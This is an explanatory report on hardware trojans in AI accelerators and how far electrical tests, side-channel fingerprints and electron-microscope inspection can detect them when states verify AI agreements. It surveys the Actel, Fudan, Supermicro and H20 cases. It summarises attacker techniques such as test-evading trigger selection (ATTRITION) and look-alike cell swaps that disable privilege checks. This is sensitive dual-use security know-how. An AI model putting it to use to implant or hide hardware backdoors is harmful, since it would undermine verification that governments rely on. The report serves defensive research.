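The researchers tested this on two radio boards with FPGAs. The FPGAs had no room for the accelerator, so the weights were supplied from outside. At 3,105 bytes a second, a 22-megabyte image model leaked in about two hours. At that rate, a language model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take about 260 days. Data-centre GPUs also have no Wi-Fi transmitter, so an attacker would have to hide the data in network traffic or some other signal.

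| Payload | Consequence for a verifier | Closest demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| False usage counter | The chip under-reports how much it has computed | None among these trojans |
| Hidden operating mode | The chip runs firmware or jobs that its report omits | Yang and colleagues flipped a privilege bit in a fabricated general-purpose processor |
| Secretly replaced weights | The model in memory has the right hash, but the chip runs a different one | Warnecke and colleagues, on an FPGA accelerator |
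| Leaked device key | Another computer can sign reports in the chip's name | Perez and Pagliarini leaked cipher keys from fabricated chips that were not accelerators |
| Leaked weights | A rival steals the model, so its owner may refuse inspections | Barbaza and colleagues, on radio boards without an accelerator |
| Sabotage | Results become unreliable and the other side gets the blame | *FINN-Tro*, on an FPGA accelerator |

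Nobody has publicly shown an AI accelerator that does forbidden work and produces a clean attestation report, although researchers have demonstrated the parts of one on different devices.

### Hidden keys in Actel and Fudan chips

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported a backdoor in the Actel ProASIC3, an FPGA with military and civilian customers, in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*. They measured a side channel while sending commands to the chip's test port, which let them find undocumented functions and extract the secret key that unlocks them. They reported that someone with the key could read out the customer's design, replace its security keys or permanently damage the chip. The functions were in the silicon, so no update could remove them.

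Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied that it had designed a way around its customers' security. It said that the chip has an internal facility for factory tests and failure analysis, that it disables this facility in every chip it ships, and that nobody can enter it on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode. The company and the researchers therefore agreed that a privileged test facility existed but disagreed about whether an outsider could open it. Some early press coverage blamed China, but the paper contains no evidence that a foundry added the circuit, and a test function left in by the designer explains the findings better.

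The second case is harder to dispute, because anyone with a suitable card reader can repeat the test. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the security firm Quarkslab found that every FM11RF08S, a contactless card chip made by Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, accepts the same undocumented key. An attacker who has a card for a few minutes can use that key to recover the card's other keys and copy the card. Hotels and offices use cards of this type to open doors.

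Teuwen found a different shared key in an older Fudan chip, and that key also opened some old cards from NXP and Infineon. Because the key works across three brands, it seems more likely to have been part of the design, or copied along with it, than added at one factory. We don't know whether Fudan meant it for testing or for secret access, but the risk to users is the same.

A designer's key, like any change made during design, is in the layout file and in every chip, so one researcher with one chip can expose it for all customers. A foundry trojan is not in the layout file, and the foundry may have added it to only some of the chips.

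A design mistake can also look like a deliberate implant. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, simulated part of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. The module that receives configuration requests accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and passed 30 of them on to other parts of the accelerator. The researchers do not call this a vulnerability in any product, because a surrounding system may block unauthorised requests first. An outsider who found the same behaviour in a closed chip would have trouble telling whether the check was left out by mistake or on purpose.

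### Bloomberg's reports on Supermicro

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. It said that Chinese military operatives had placed chips the size of a grain of rice on server boards made for Supermicro, a US company, at subcontractors' factories in China. The servers had supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The article relied on 17 unnamed sources.

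Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine a sample of its boards and reported in December 2018 that the firm had found no malicious hardware. This is weaker evidence than an independent search of customers' servers would have been, because Supermicro paid for the examination and supplied the boards.

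Bloomberg's follow-up article in February 2021, *The Long Hack*, described a longer series of US investigations, including one into altered start-up firmware on Pentagon servers, and named some former officials who said they had been briefed. Supermicro again rejected the account. Bloomberg has not retracted either article, but nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards, so the allegation remains unproven.

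Even if it is true, it describes an extra component on a board, with the processor dies unaltered. An inspector could look for the component by comparing boards, without opening any chips.

### China's questions about the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting documents. The regulator's reasons, quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), were that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking and location functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. The statement cited no test of an H20 and no suspicious circuit.

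NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, added that the chips have no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in such functions would give hackers a weakness to exploit. China would find this hard to check because the GPU's internals are closed.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. A company can offer location checks using software and a GPU's existing attestation functions. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built such software for customers who choose to install it. A manufacturer that can revoke certificates also has some power over chips it has sold, as NVIDIA does over attestation. Neither capability requires a trojan, and a statement that a chip has no backdoor doesn't rule out either one.

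In 2026 the dispute shifted to the more powerful H200, which the US government had cleared for sale to China. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that in January Beijing limited imports to special cases such as university research, and that one person told Reuters the wording amounted to a ban for the time being. Observers suggested several motives, including security worries, support for Chinese chipmakers and leverage in trade talks. Later in the year, a New York Times investigation carried in The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) found that NVIDIA was selling few H200s to China and that Beijing had been slow to approve purchases. These restrictions would make sense whether or not Beijing believed there was a back door, so they are weak evidence about the H20. No public technical evidence of a back door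 in the H20 appears to have followed.

### Why there may be no confirmed case

The lack of a confirmed foundry trojan is not very reassuring, because few people can search for one thoroughly. According to Warnecke and colleagues, an inspector searching a fixed chip has to image it layer by layer under an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit, and then recognise a malicious function in an undocumented design. Customers rarely have the layout file to compare with the reconstructed circuit. Companies and intelligence agencies able to do this work may prefer to keep a discovery secret.

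A trojan that rarely activates also gives nobody a reason to search for it. Amgain and colleagues note that the failure it causes would look like a random glitch. They acknowledge that incidents in AI accelerators have not been widely observed, and cite known backdoors in military-grade FPGAs as evidence that the threat is realistic. The Actel case shows that chips can contain hidden access, but it is weak evidence that foundries add it.

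Foundry trojans may also be rare because attackers have easier options. A US National Security Agency document published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014 describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the equipment on. This takes much less preparation than altering a chip design, and the agency can choose which customers to target. A foundry that altered its masks would leave evidence in every chip made from them and risk its business if a customer found that evidence.

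The public record is evidence against trojans that often cause visible failures, because engineers investigate faults that recur across many chips. It is much weaker evidence against dormant ones. The record also comes mostly from ordinary trade, where a foundry has little to gain from sabotaging a customer. When a state's rival makes the chips that monitor an AI agreement, the manufacturer has a much stronger motive.

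## Can electrical tests find an implant?

Electrical tests can find an implant that is large, badly hidden or already switched on, but they usually miss a small one that has not been triggered. A tester can feed the chip inputs until the trojan produces a wrong answer, or measure a side channel, such as power consumption or delay, and look for the extra circuit's effect on it.

### Why factory tests miss a dormant circuit

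Factory tests check for manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck at 0 or a path that is too slow. Software generates these tests from the chip's design by finding, for each wire, an input that would give a wrong output if the wire were stuck. A trojan added by the foundry is not in the design, so the software produces no test for it. The defect tests reveal it only if one of them happens to set off its trigger.

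Suppose the trojan activates only on one specific 64-bit value. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A tester who tries a billion values a second for a year gets through about 3.2 × 10^16, or 0.17%. The same tester could try every value of a 40-bit trigger in 18 minutes, but each extra bit doubles the search and adds only a few gates to the trojan.

Some triggers do not depend on a particular input. A trojan with a 50-bit counter that advances a billion times a second switches on after 13 days of continuous running. A factory test cannot run long enough to trigger it, but a data-centre GPU easily can.

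*ATTRITION* (Gohil, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used a commercial program, Synopsys TestMAX, to generate tests for eight circuits. Picking trigger wires at random was then enough to find trojans that none of those tests set off.

### Tests aimed at rarely used wires

An attacker can build a trigger by tapping just a few wires inside the chip. As with A2, the best wires to tap are those that almost always carry the same value. If each of four such wires takes its rare value for one input in a thousand, independently of the others, all four do so together for one input in a trillion.

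The defender can find the same wires by simulating the design. MERO, a method from 2009, uses them to generate tests, as *AdaTest* (2022) and *Design for Trust utilizing Rareness Reduction* (2023) describe:

1. Simulate the circuit and list the wires that take one of their two values less often than a chosen threshold.
2. Start with a large pool of random inputs and flip bits in them to bring more rare wires to their rare values.
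3. Continue until every rare wire has taken its rare value at least N times.

If N is large enough, the wires of an unknown trigger should all reach their rare values together in at least one test. This works fairly well on small circuits, but on a MIPS processor MERO's tests set off only 0.2% of the triggers, according to *DETERRENT* (2022). Larger circuits have too many possible triggers, since 1,000 rare wires allow about 41 billion combinations of four.

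TARMAC, from 2021, looks for groups of rare wires that a single input can bring to their rare values at the same time. One test covers every trigger an attacker could build from wires in the group. A group of 50 wires, for example, contains 230,300 possible four-wire triggers. *DETERRENT* reports that TARMAC outperforms MERO by a factor of 71 on average, but notes that TARMAC's results depend on which groups it happens to sample.

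A designer can also make the tester's job easier. *Design for Trust utilizing Rareness Reduction* proposes circuits with fewer rare wires, so that MERO has fewer to cover and reaches them more often by chance. The designer has to do this before manufacture, and some wires, such as the division-by-zero signal that A2 tapped, will stay rare regardless.

### Triggers chosen to evade the tests

The inventors of these methods tested them on trojans triggered by randomly chosen rare wires. A real attacker would choose the wires more carefully, so Gohil and colleagues built ATTRITION, a program that does the same. They assume an attacker at the foundry who knows which methods the defender might use but has not seen the test inputs.

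ATTRITION first builds many random groups of rare wires that can take their rare values together, as a rough guide to what a good test might activate. It then learns by trial and error to pick four wires, one at a time. It earns 500 points if the four can take their rare values together but no single group contains them all. It loses 1,000 points for adding a wire that conflicts with the others, because such a trigger could never fire.

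The researchers tried 100 randomly chosen triggers and 100 of ATTRITION's on each of eight circuits, which had between 1,801 and 193,141 gates. The table gives the average share of trojans each set of tests detected.

| Tests | Random triggers detected | ATTRITION's triggers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 6% | 4% |
| MERO | 20% | 10% |
| GA+SAT (a genetic algorithm with a logic solver) | 49% | 12% |
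| TGRL (reinforcement learning), four circuits only | 41% | 23% |
| TARMAC | 86% | 25% |
| All of these combined | 86% | 36% |

The TGRL figures are probably too low, because the tests the researchers received did not match two of the four circuits. TARMAC did worst on the large designs, finding 13% of ATTRITION's trojans in the mor1kx processor, 5% in a GPS module and 1% in an AES circuit. When the triggers used more wires, up to ten, it found none in these three designs. But TARMAC caught 87% of the trojans that Gohil and colleagues had selected only for evading TestMAX's ordinary factory tests.

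All of these experiments were simulated. Gohil and colleagues had to rewrite most of the detection methods themselves because the originals were not public, and they gave each method 24 hours to generate its tests. A defender with more time and tests would find more. But the experiment also gave the defender the full design and direct control of every flip-flop through the chip's test connections. A root of trust may well lack those connections, as Intel's random number generator does. A government checking a rival's GPUs would normally have neither the design nor this control, so it could not draw up MERO's list of rare wires.

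### Fingerprints from power and delay

A trojan draws a little power even while dormant. Its transistors leak current, and the gates in its trigger may switch when the signals on the wires they tap change. It also puts a small load on those wires, which slows their signals. A tester can therefore look for a trojan without triggering it.

Agrawal and colleagues (2007) proposed taking a fingerprint of a batch of chips:

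1. Run a fixed set of inputs on a few chips from the batch and record their power consumption.
2. Calculate the normal signal and how far these chips differ from one another.
3. Open the same chips and confirm that they contain no trojan, which destroys them.
4. Run the inputs on the remaining chips and flag any whose signal falls outside the normal range.

"Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting" reports that power simulations of representative circuits could be used to detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. Finding smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would, according to the paper, require changes to the design process.

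Later researchers applied the idea to other measurements. To measure delay, a tester can raise the clock speed step by step until a path fails. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (2019), Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues transmit a signal towards the chip and analyse the reflection, which changes as the circuits inside switch. They report that this can reveal dormant trojans from outside the chip.

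Whatever the tester measures, the trojan's contribution has to exceed the normal variation between honest chips, the same manufacturing variation that PUFs rely on. A single reading can be written as

reading = m + v + t + e

where m is the average for honest chips, v is this chip's own deviation from that average, t is the trojan's contribution and e is measurement noise. The noise changes from one reading to the next, so averaging n readings reduces it by a factor of √n. The chip's deviation v is the same in every reading, and averaging does nothing to it.

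Suppose that trojan-free chips typically differ by 1% and that a single reading has 10% noise. Averaging 10,000 readings reduces the noise to 0.1%, but the chips still differ by 1%. A trojan that adds 0.01% shifts its chip by a hundredth of that normal variation, so a million more readings would barely help the tester detect it.

Averaging over many chips reduces v, but it can only reveal a difference between two groups. To find a 0.01% shift at three standard errors, the tester would need about 180,000 chips known to be clean and as many suspect ones. Ordinary differences between production runs could easily cause a shift of that size.

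The tester can do better by choosing inputs that make suspicious wires switch while the rest of the chip switches little. The strongest such method that Gohil and colleagues tried was MaxSense, where a trojan counts as detected if it changes the chip's switching activity by more than 10%. MaxSense detected 55% of the trojans with random triggers and 17% of those with triggers chosen by ATTRITION. On both processors and the GPS module, it missed at least 97% of the trojans, regardless of how the researchers had chosen them.

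Circuit size explains much of this. With random inputs and random triggers, the largest change in switching was 1.13% in a circuit of 2,416 gates and 0.004% in the GPS module, which has 80 times as many gates.

### A few gates among 80 billion transistors

If the most sensitive end of Agrawal and colleagues' range held for a chip as large as the H100, the smallest detectable trojan would have about 8 million transistors. A trojan of ten simple gates has about 40, so it would be 200,000 times too small to detect. On an accelerator that draws 700 watts, a 1% difference between trojan-free chips is 7 watts. A2's trigger needed at most half a microwatt, so that difference is at least 14 million times larger.

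Measuring the whole chip therefore won't work, but the tester may be able to measure just one part. If a root of trust had a million transistors and the tester could measure it alone, the same 40 transistors would be one part in 25,000. That is still beyond the range in the 2007 simulations, but much closer to it. The rest of the die leaks current even when idle, so the tester would need sensors beside the root of trust or a separate power supply for it. The manufacturer has to provide either one, and a verifier who distrusts the manufacturer cannot simply accept the sensors' readings.

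Delay measurements are local, since a tester can time a single path. But A2 slowed its wire by only about a picosecond, and ordinary variation between chips can hide a change that small.

Some implants, such as the look-alike cell swaps of Dorschel and colleagues, add no gates to measure. The researchers did not try to find their swaps by electrical or side-channel tests, but they assume this would be very hard. The attacker still has to choose the swaps carefully, because a cell that gives wrong results during normal operation would fail the ordinary factory tests, which check every cell in the design.

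### Doing without a golden chip

Fingerprinting needs golden chips, which are known to be free of trojans, and these are hard to obtain. Opening a chip shows only whether that chip is clean, and a foundry can alter some wafers but not others. If the foundry alters every wafer and inspectors miss the change, the trojan becomes part of the fingerprint and every altered chip counts as normal. Even with real golden chips, process variation can hide a small trojan from a direct comparison, according to *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022).

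Testers can instead calculate from the design how a trojan-free chip should behave. The result is only as accurate as the model of the factory's process, so *LASCA* (2020) trains a neural network on timing data from the design and on delays measured in the finished chips. The network learns how the factory's chips differ from the designer's predictions. A path that is still slower than the corrected prediction may have a trojan attached. All such methods assume that the design contains no trojan and that the tester has a copy of it, so, like R2D2, they do little for a state that suspects the designer.

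A tester can also compare a chip with itself. Two regions with the same circuit should draw similar power when they do the same work, and one region should draw the same power each time it repeats a task. Neither comparison needs a golden chip, and both cancel the variation between dies, although two regions of one die still differ slightly. Repeating a task can expose a trojan with a counter, because the counter is in a different state each time.

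Comparing blocks on the same die seems well suited to GPUs, which contain many copies of the same computing block. But if a foundry alters the block before copying it across the layout, every copy contains the trojan and the copies still match. The root of trust may have no second copy on the die to compare it with.

### Detectors that learn from power traces

Many recent detectors use a machine-learning model trained on recordings of a chip's power consumption, called traces. *An AI-Enabled Side Channel Power Analysis Based Hardware Trojan Detection Method* (2024) extracts features from each trace's shape and frequencies, and reports higher accuracy than baseline models on the same data. *Robust Hardware Trojan Detection Leveraging Dual Domain Features* also uses both kinds of features and combines several models. A model that learns from labelled examples of trojans may fail on a new design,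 and an attacker can test a new trojan against published detectors before using it.

In *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis*, Sarker and Dofe detect trojans without training on labelled examples of them. They used 40,000 power traces from an AES circuit on an FPGA, half of them recorded with a trojan present. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a trace and then reconstructs it, on clean traces only. The trojan could be detected because the autoencoder reconstructed its traces noticeably worse. The method still needs a trusted circuit to supply the clean traces. This trojan was also easy to detect, because a ring oscillator draws extra power the whole time it is on.

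*MacLeR* (2020) monitors a microprocessor while it runs and reports an accuracy of 96.256%. The monitor takes up 0.025% of the chip's area. The paper also claims that trojans change its detailed power profiles far more than process variation does. This may hold for a small processor running known instructions.

A detector with 96% accuracy would produce many false alarms in a large fleet. Suppose that 10 accelerators out of 10,000 contain a trojan and that the detector misclassifies 3.744% of both altered and unaltered chips. It would flag nine or ten of the altered chips along with about 374 unaltered ones. Because nearly all the flagged chips would be unaltered, someone would have to open them to find the trojans, or accuse a rival on evidence that is usually wrong.

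There is less work on accelerators. *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (2023) uses readings from a sensor on the same FPGA as an accelerator to detect attacks on the AI model, such as doctored inputs, but it does not look for implants. Baltagi and colleagues (2026), whom Ahmed and colleagues cite, address implants in *ML-Based Hardware Trojan Detection in AI Accelerators via Power Side-Channel Analysis*.

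FINN-Tro, a trojan that Ahmed and colleagues built, changed power draw so little that a detector might miss it. The two unaltered accelerators drew 1.642 and 2.085 watts. Adding the trojan changed this by at most 11 milliwatts, or about 0.5%, and ten of the twelve altered versions drew slightly less power than the originals. The design software had to lay out the circuit again for each version, which probably affected power draw more than the trojan's own gates did. A detector that flags only extra power would have passed those ten versions, including the most damaging one.

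## Can a microscope find an implant in an opened chip?

Inspectors who open a chip, image it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the chip's layout file can find changes to a single standard cell, far smaller than anything electrical tests reveal. They can still miss a swap between two cells that look alike. The inspection destroys the chip and requires a layout file the inspectors can trust.

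### From sealed package to cell-by-cell comparison

The standard cells lie at the bottom of the circuit, beneath a stack of wiring layers. An inspector working from the top has to strip these layers one at a time. In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, came from the other side and removed the silicon under the cells:

1. A computer-controlled mill thins the back of the chip.
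2. A chemical, choline hydroxide, etches away the remaining silicon until the underside of the cells shows.
3. An SEM photographs this surface in small tiles that overlap by 10%.
4. Software stitches the tiles into one picture.
5. A second program reads the position and outline of every cell from the layout file and places them over the picture. The picture is a mirror image because the microscope looks from behind. Stitching errors also distort it into a slight trapezoid, so the program has to correct the perspective as well as the scale and rotation.
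6. The program cuts out each cell and checks it against the layout file.

The most useful features in these pictures are the vias, vertical metal contacts between layers, which appear as bright spots. To find added cells, the program looks for vias where the layout file has only filler. To find swapped cells, it uses one cell of each type as a template and compares it with every other cell that has the same label. If cells look similar overall, it compares them again using only the vias.

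When preparing the sample, the technician must remove the last of the silicon evenly because an SEM is very sensitive to the thickness of the material at the surface, according to *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023). The microscope also needs careful adjustment. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, notes that the best settings differ between instruments even for the same layer of the same chip.

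### Thirty-seven of forty changes found

Puschner and colleagues split into a red team and a blue team. The red team made ten changes at random positions on each of four chips, and the blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were. On each chip, four changes simulated a logic cell added in place of filler, and six simulated one logic cell replaced by another of the same size. In total, the changes affected 40 of about 3.4 million cells.

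| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
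| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The blue team found every added cell but missed three replaced cells, all on the 28-nanometre chip. That chip had six replacements, too few to establish how often the method fails at that size. If each replacement had the same chance of being missed, missing three of six would be consistent with any miss rate from about 12% to 88%.

Across the four chips, the software raised one false alarm for every 6,600 cells. Dirt affected 161 cells. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers expected better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips.

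None of the four chips contained a trojan. Moos had designed them during his doctoral research, and the team could not alter them after manufacture, so he altered the layout files instead. This is a fair test of the comparison because, if the file specifies a NOR cell and the chip has a NAND cell, the mismatch is the same whether someone changed the file or the chip.

The test is less realistic in other ways. The red team chose its positions at random, so the changes did not form a working trojan, and a foundry can alter silicon in ways that an edited cell list does not reproduce. A2's analog trigger would probably stand out because it puts transistors and contacts where the file has filler. Doping changes leave the vias in place, and so does Heidary and Joardar's ageing attack, which swaps wires between cells and would probably not appear in an image of the cells alone.

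### Cells that look the same and do the opposite

The three misses could have come from poor images or from cells that are hard to tell apart in any image. Dorschel and colleagues used the same pictures in 2026 to separate the two explanations. They first built a clean model of each cell type:

1. Take 50 cells of the type and locate the vias in each.
2. Shift the 50 patterns until as many vias as possible coincide.
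3. Keep a via only if it appears in most of the cells, which removes specks and other image errors.
4. Average the positions of the vias that remain.

They then compared the models of cells that have the same width but do different jobs. They counted two vias as matching if they lay closer together than half the chip's minimum feature spacing, and calculated

similarity = matching vias / all distinct vias in the two cells

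For example, one cell in the paper has 13 vias and another has 15. Twelve vias match, leaving one unmatched in the first cell and three in the second, so there are 16 distinct vias in total. The similarity is the number of matches divided by this total, 12/16 or 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are the same.

The researchers also used these models to search again for the cells the red team had replaced. Their program flags a possible swap when another cell type fits the image clearly better than the type in the layout file. The table compares its false alarms with those of the original method.

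| Node | Average similarity | Pairs with a score of 1 | Replaced cells found | False alarms, originally | False alarms, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The new program found all six replacements at 28 nanometres, so the images contained enough information to detect them, but the original software had not used it. At 65 nanometres, the new program mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. The older method did well there because it also uses the shapes of the insulating trenches around the transistors. Dorschel and colleagues therefore suggest using both methods.

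These results depend on the red team having chosen its cells at random. A better-informed attacker would choose from the pairs with a score of 1. Four of the five such pairs at 28 nanometres are an inverter and a buffer, a cell that passes its input on unchanged. The fifth is an XOR cell, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell, which outputs 1 when they are the same. The two cells in each pair have opposite outputs, and the researchers call these pairs invisible inversions.

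To see how often a swap would escape detection, they checked whether their program would accept every cell of one type in a pair as the other type. For the five pairs at 28 nanometres, it nearly always accepted the swap. The program performed much better from the sixth pair on, where the score is still 0.99.

### A back door made of two or three swaps

A circuit in the Ibex processor checks whether the current program has enough privilege for what it is trying to do. Dorschel and colleagues altered that circuit so that every check passes. They needed two swaps between inverters and buffers in a 28-nanometre version of the processor, and three between XNOR and XOR cells in a 65-nanometre version. The new cells connect to the wiring at the same points as the old ones, so no wires had to move. In a processor altered like this, any program can read secret keys from protected memory or bypass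 the checks on firmware at start-up.

The researchers drew complete layouts, which passed the usual checks before manufacture, and tested them in simulation, but did not have the chips made. They used the cell libraries of the chips that Puschner and colleagues had imaged, so they had pictures of nearly all the cells and could predict how the altered processor would look.

The evidence is stronger for the 28-nanometre version. No pair at 65 nanometres has a score of 1, and the program missed about half the swaps in the two hardest pairs with enough cells to judge. If it had an even chance of missing each of the three swaps, independently of the others, it would miss all three only one time in eight. But an inspector would have to find the swaps it caught among more than 5,000 false alarms.

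Like Becker's generator, both versions have the weakness of being always on. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that a tester could expose the back door by running a program that attempts something forbidden and seeing whether the processor refuses. They expect that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps. The attacker would have to build the trigger from look-alike cells that are already in useful places, and nobody has yet shown that this can be done. For now, invisible swaps are a proven way to hide a simple change from a microscope, but not from every test.

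### Why sharper images are not enough

A sharper image helps when noise has blurred a real difference in via positions. But the two cells in a perfect-score pair have their vias in the same places, so a program that looks only at vias could not tell them apart even in a flawless image. Dorschel and colleagues had already removed most of the noise by combining 50 cells, and the patterns still matched.

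An inspector therefore needs to look at something else, and could strip the chip from the front down to its lowest wiring layer. This might distinguish some similar pairs, such as an inverter and a NOR cell in the 40-nanometre library, but the researchers expect little or no visible difference between the matching XOR and XNOR cells at 90 nanometres. Working from the front also exposes more materials, which makes the sample harder to prepare, and the software has to compare the outlines of wires instead of points. Images that show dopants, such as those of Sugawara and colleagues, may distinguish some pairs but would be costly across a whole die.

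An inspector could use the slow method only for the cells that need it and the fast method for the rest. On the 28-nanometre test chip, the nine cell types in the five perfect-score pairs account for about 9,600 cells, or 0.7% of the total. A designer who knows about the problem can also leave these cell types out.

Smaller features seem to make the problem worse. The average similarity was about the same in the three older libraries and much higher at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues think tighter packing forces cells into more regular patterns, and they predict the trend will continue. They had only one library at 28 nanometres and none below it, so their prediction is a guess about the processes used for current accelerators.

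They also note that "indistinguishable" applies only to these particular pictures, taken from the back, and to the software they used. All their pairs except the one at 40 nanometres show subtle structural differences besides the vias, but it is unclear whether an inspector could rely on those differences. They considered only swaps within one cell library.

### How long an H100 would take

The die of an H100 measures 814 square millimetres, according to NVIDIA (2022). Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours for 0.962 square millimetres of their 28-nanometre chip. At that rate,

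814 / 0.962 × 36 ≈ 30,500 hours

or three and a half years of continuous imaging. The estimate is rough even for their own microscope. The rate for the 65-nanometre chip gives about 10,000 hours, and the rate for the 40-nanometre chip gives about 41,000.

They used a laboratory microscope with a single electron beam, and faster instruments exist. Eberle, Mikula and colleagues (2015) report in *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* that scanning with many beams at once is close to 100 times as fast. That would reduce 30,500 hours to about 13 days.

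ZEISS, which makes these microscopes, says its 91-beam MultiSEM 706 covers a square centimetre in about three hours at a pixel size of 3.5 nanometres. At that speed, imaging an H100 die would take 24 hours and produce about 66 terabytes of images, assuming one byte per pixel. This is 1,250 times as fast as the laboratory microscope. Parallel beams account for perhaps a factor of 100, and the rest presumably comes from faster scanning or larger pixels. Either could make similar cells harder to tell apart.

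*A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) describes a still faster instrument from the same company. In 0.6 seconds, it recorded a field of view a quarter of a millimetre wide on a stripped graphics processor, using 1.7 billion pixels of 5 nanometres each. At that speed, the whole H100 die would require about 19,000 fields of view and 3.2 hours of exposure, plus time to move the sample between them.

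All these estimates must be corrected for the H100's finer features. Wccftech lists an older 28-nanometre NVIDIA processor with 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres. The H100 has 80 billion on a larger die, or 7.4 times as many per square millimetre. To capture each transistor with the same number of pixels, the microscope needs pixels 2.7 times smaller in each direction, and so 7.4 times as many per square millimetre.

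| Microscope | H100 die at the original pixel size | H100 die with 7.4 times as many pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory microscope of Puschner and colleagues | 30,500 hours (3.5 years) | 225,000 hours (26 years) |
| 91 beams, at the manufacturer's stated speed | 24 hours | 180 hours (7.5 days) |
| 331 beams, exposure time only | 3.2 hours | 24 hours |

The last column assumes that each microscope's original pixels were small enough for a 28-nanometre chip and that the multi-beam instruments can work at the smaller pixel size. The 91-beam microscope would need pixels of about 1.3 nanometres, well below the 3.5 nanometres in ZEISS's figures. Imaging time also grows with each new chip generation. NVIDIA's B200 has 208 billion transistors, so at the same number of pixels per transistor it would take 2.6 times as long as an H100.

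A state could spend a week on each accelerator, but that covers only the imaging. A technician first has to thin the die evenly over an area almost 850 times as large as the one on the 28-nanometre test chip. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) describes the practical challenge of levelling a layer that is very wide for its thickness. No public study appears to have compared a whole accelerator die with its layout file. ZEISS advertises its microscope for finding built-in back doors, but there is little public evidence for this use. The conference abstract *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* (2019) mentions successful data processing only in preliminary tests.

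Computing power is less of an obstacle. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a conference talk about the 2023 experiment, Walendy, e7p and Becker say that ordinary computers can handle the analysis. Dorschel and colleagues' program took about a day on a laptop to analyse the 28-nanometre chip, and spent most of that time locating vias. An H100 would take thousands of times more work, but that work is easy to divide among many machines.

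False alarms are harder to divide because a person may have to check each one. If an H100 had a billion standard cells, the newer method would raise about 62,000 false alarms at its 28-nanometre rate of 91 per 1.47 million cells. Checking them at one minute each would take roughly 1,000 hours. Imaging a second die would rule out many of them, since a change in the masks appears in the same place on every die and dust does not.

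### Imaging only the root of trust

The inspectors could save most of this time by examining only the part of the die that produces the attestation report. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* notes that an analyst can concentrate on one region and ignore the rest. At the H100's average density, a million transistors occupy about 0.01 square millimetres. Even if the root of trust and the circuits around it took up a square millimetre, the laboratory microscope would need about 12 days at the finer pixel size, and the 91-beam microscope about 13 minutes.

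The inspectors first have to find the block that signs the attestation reports. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the H100's processors performs attestation. TechInsights, a commercial laboratory, has published a map of the die's main regions in *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Tensor Core GPU TSMC Custom NVIDIA 4N FinFET Process*, but such a map does not by itself identify that block. NVIDIA could identify it, but if NVIDIA is itself a suspect, the inspectors would have to confirm the answer by tracing wires from the fuses that hold the device key. A picture of the cells taken from the back of the chip does not show those wires.

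A clean root of trust would be good evidence that the chip correctly measures and signs the data it receives, but an implant elsewhere could still feed the root of trust false data. For example, a few gates near the memory could supply the approved firmware when the root of trust computes the hash, and different firmware when the processor runs it. The trojan of Warnecke and colleagues, which swaps a model's weights as the accelerator loads them, would also lie outside the root of trust, as would an altered usage counter if the counter sits among the computing units.

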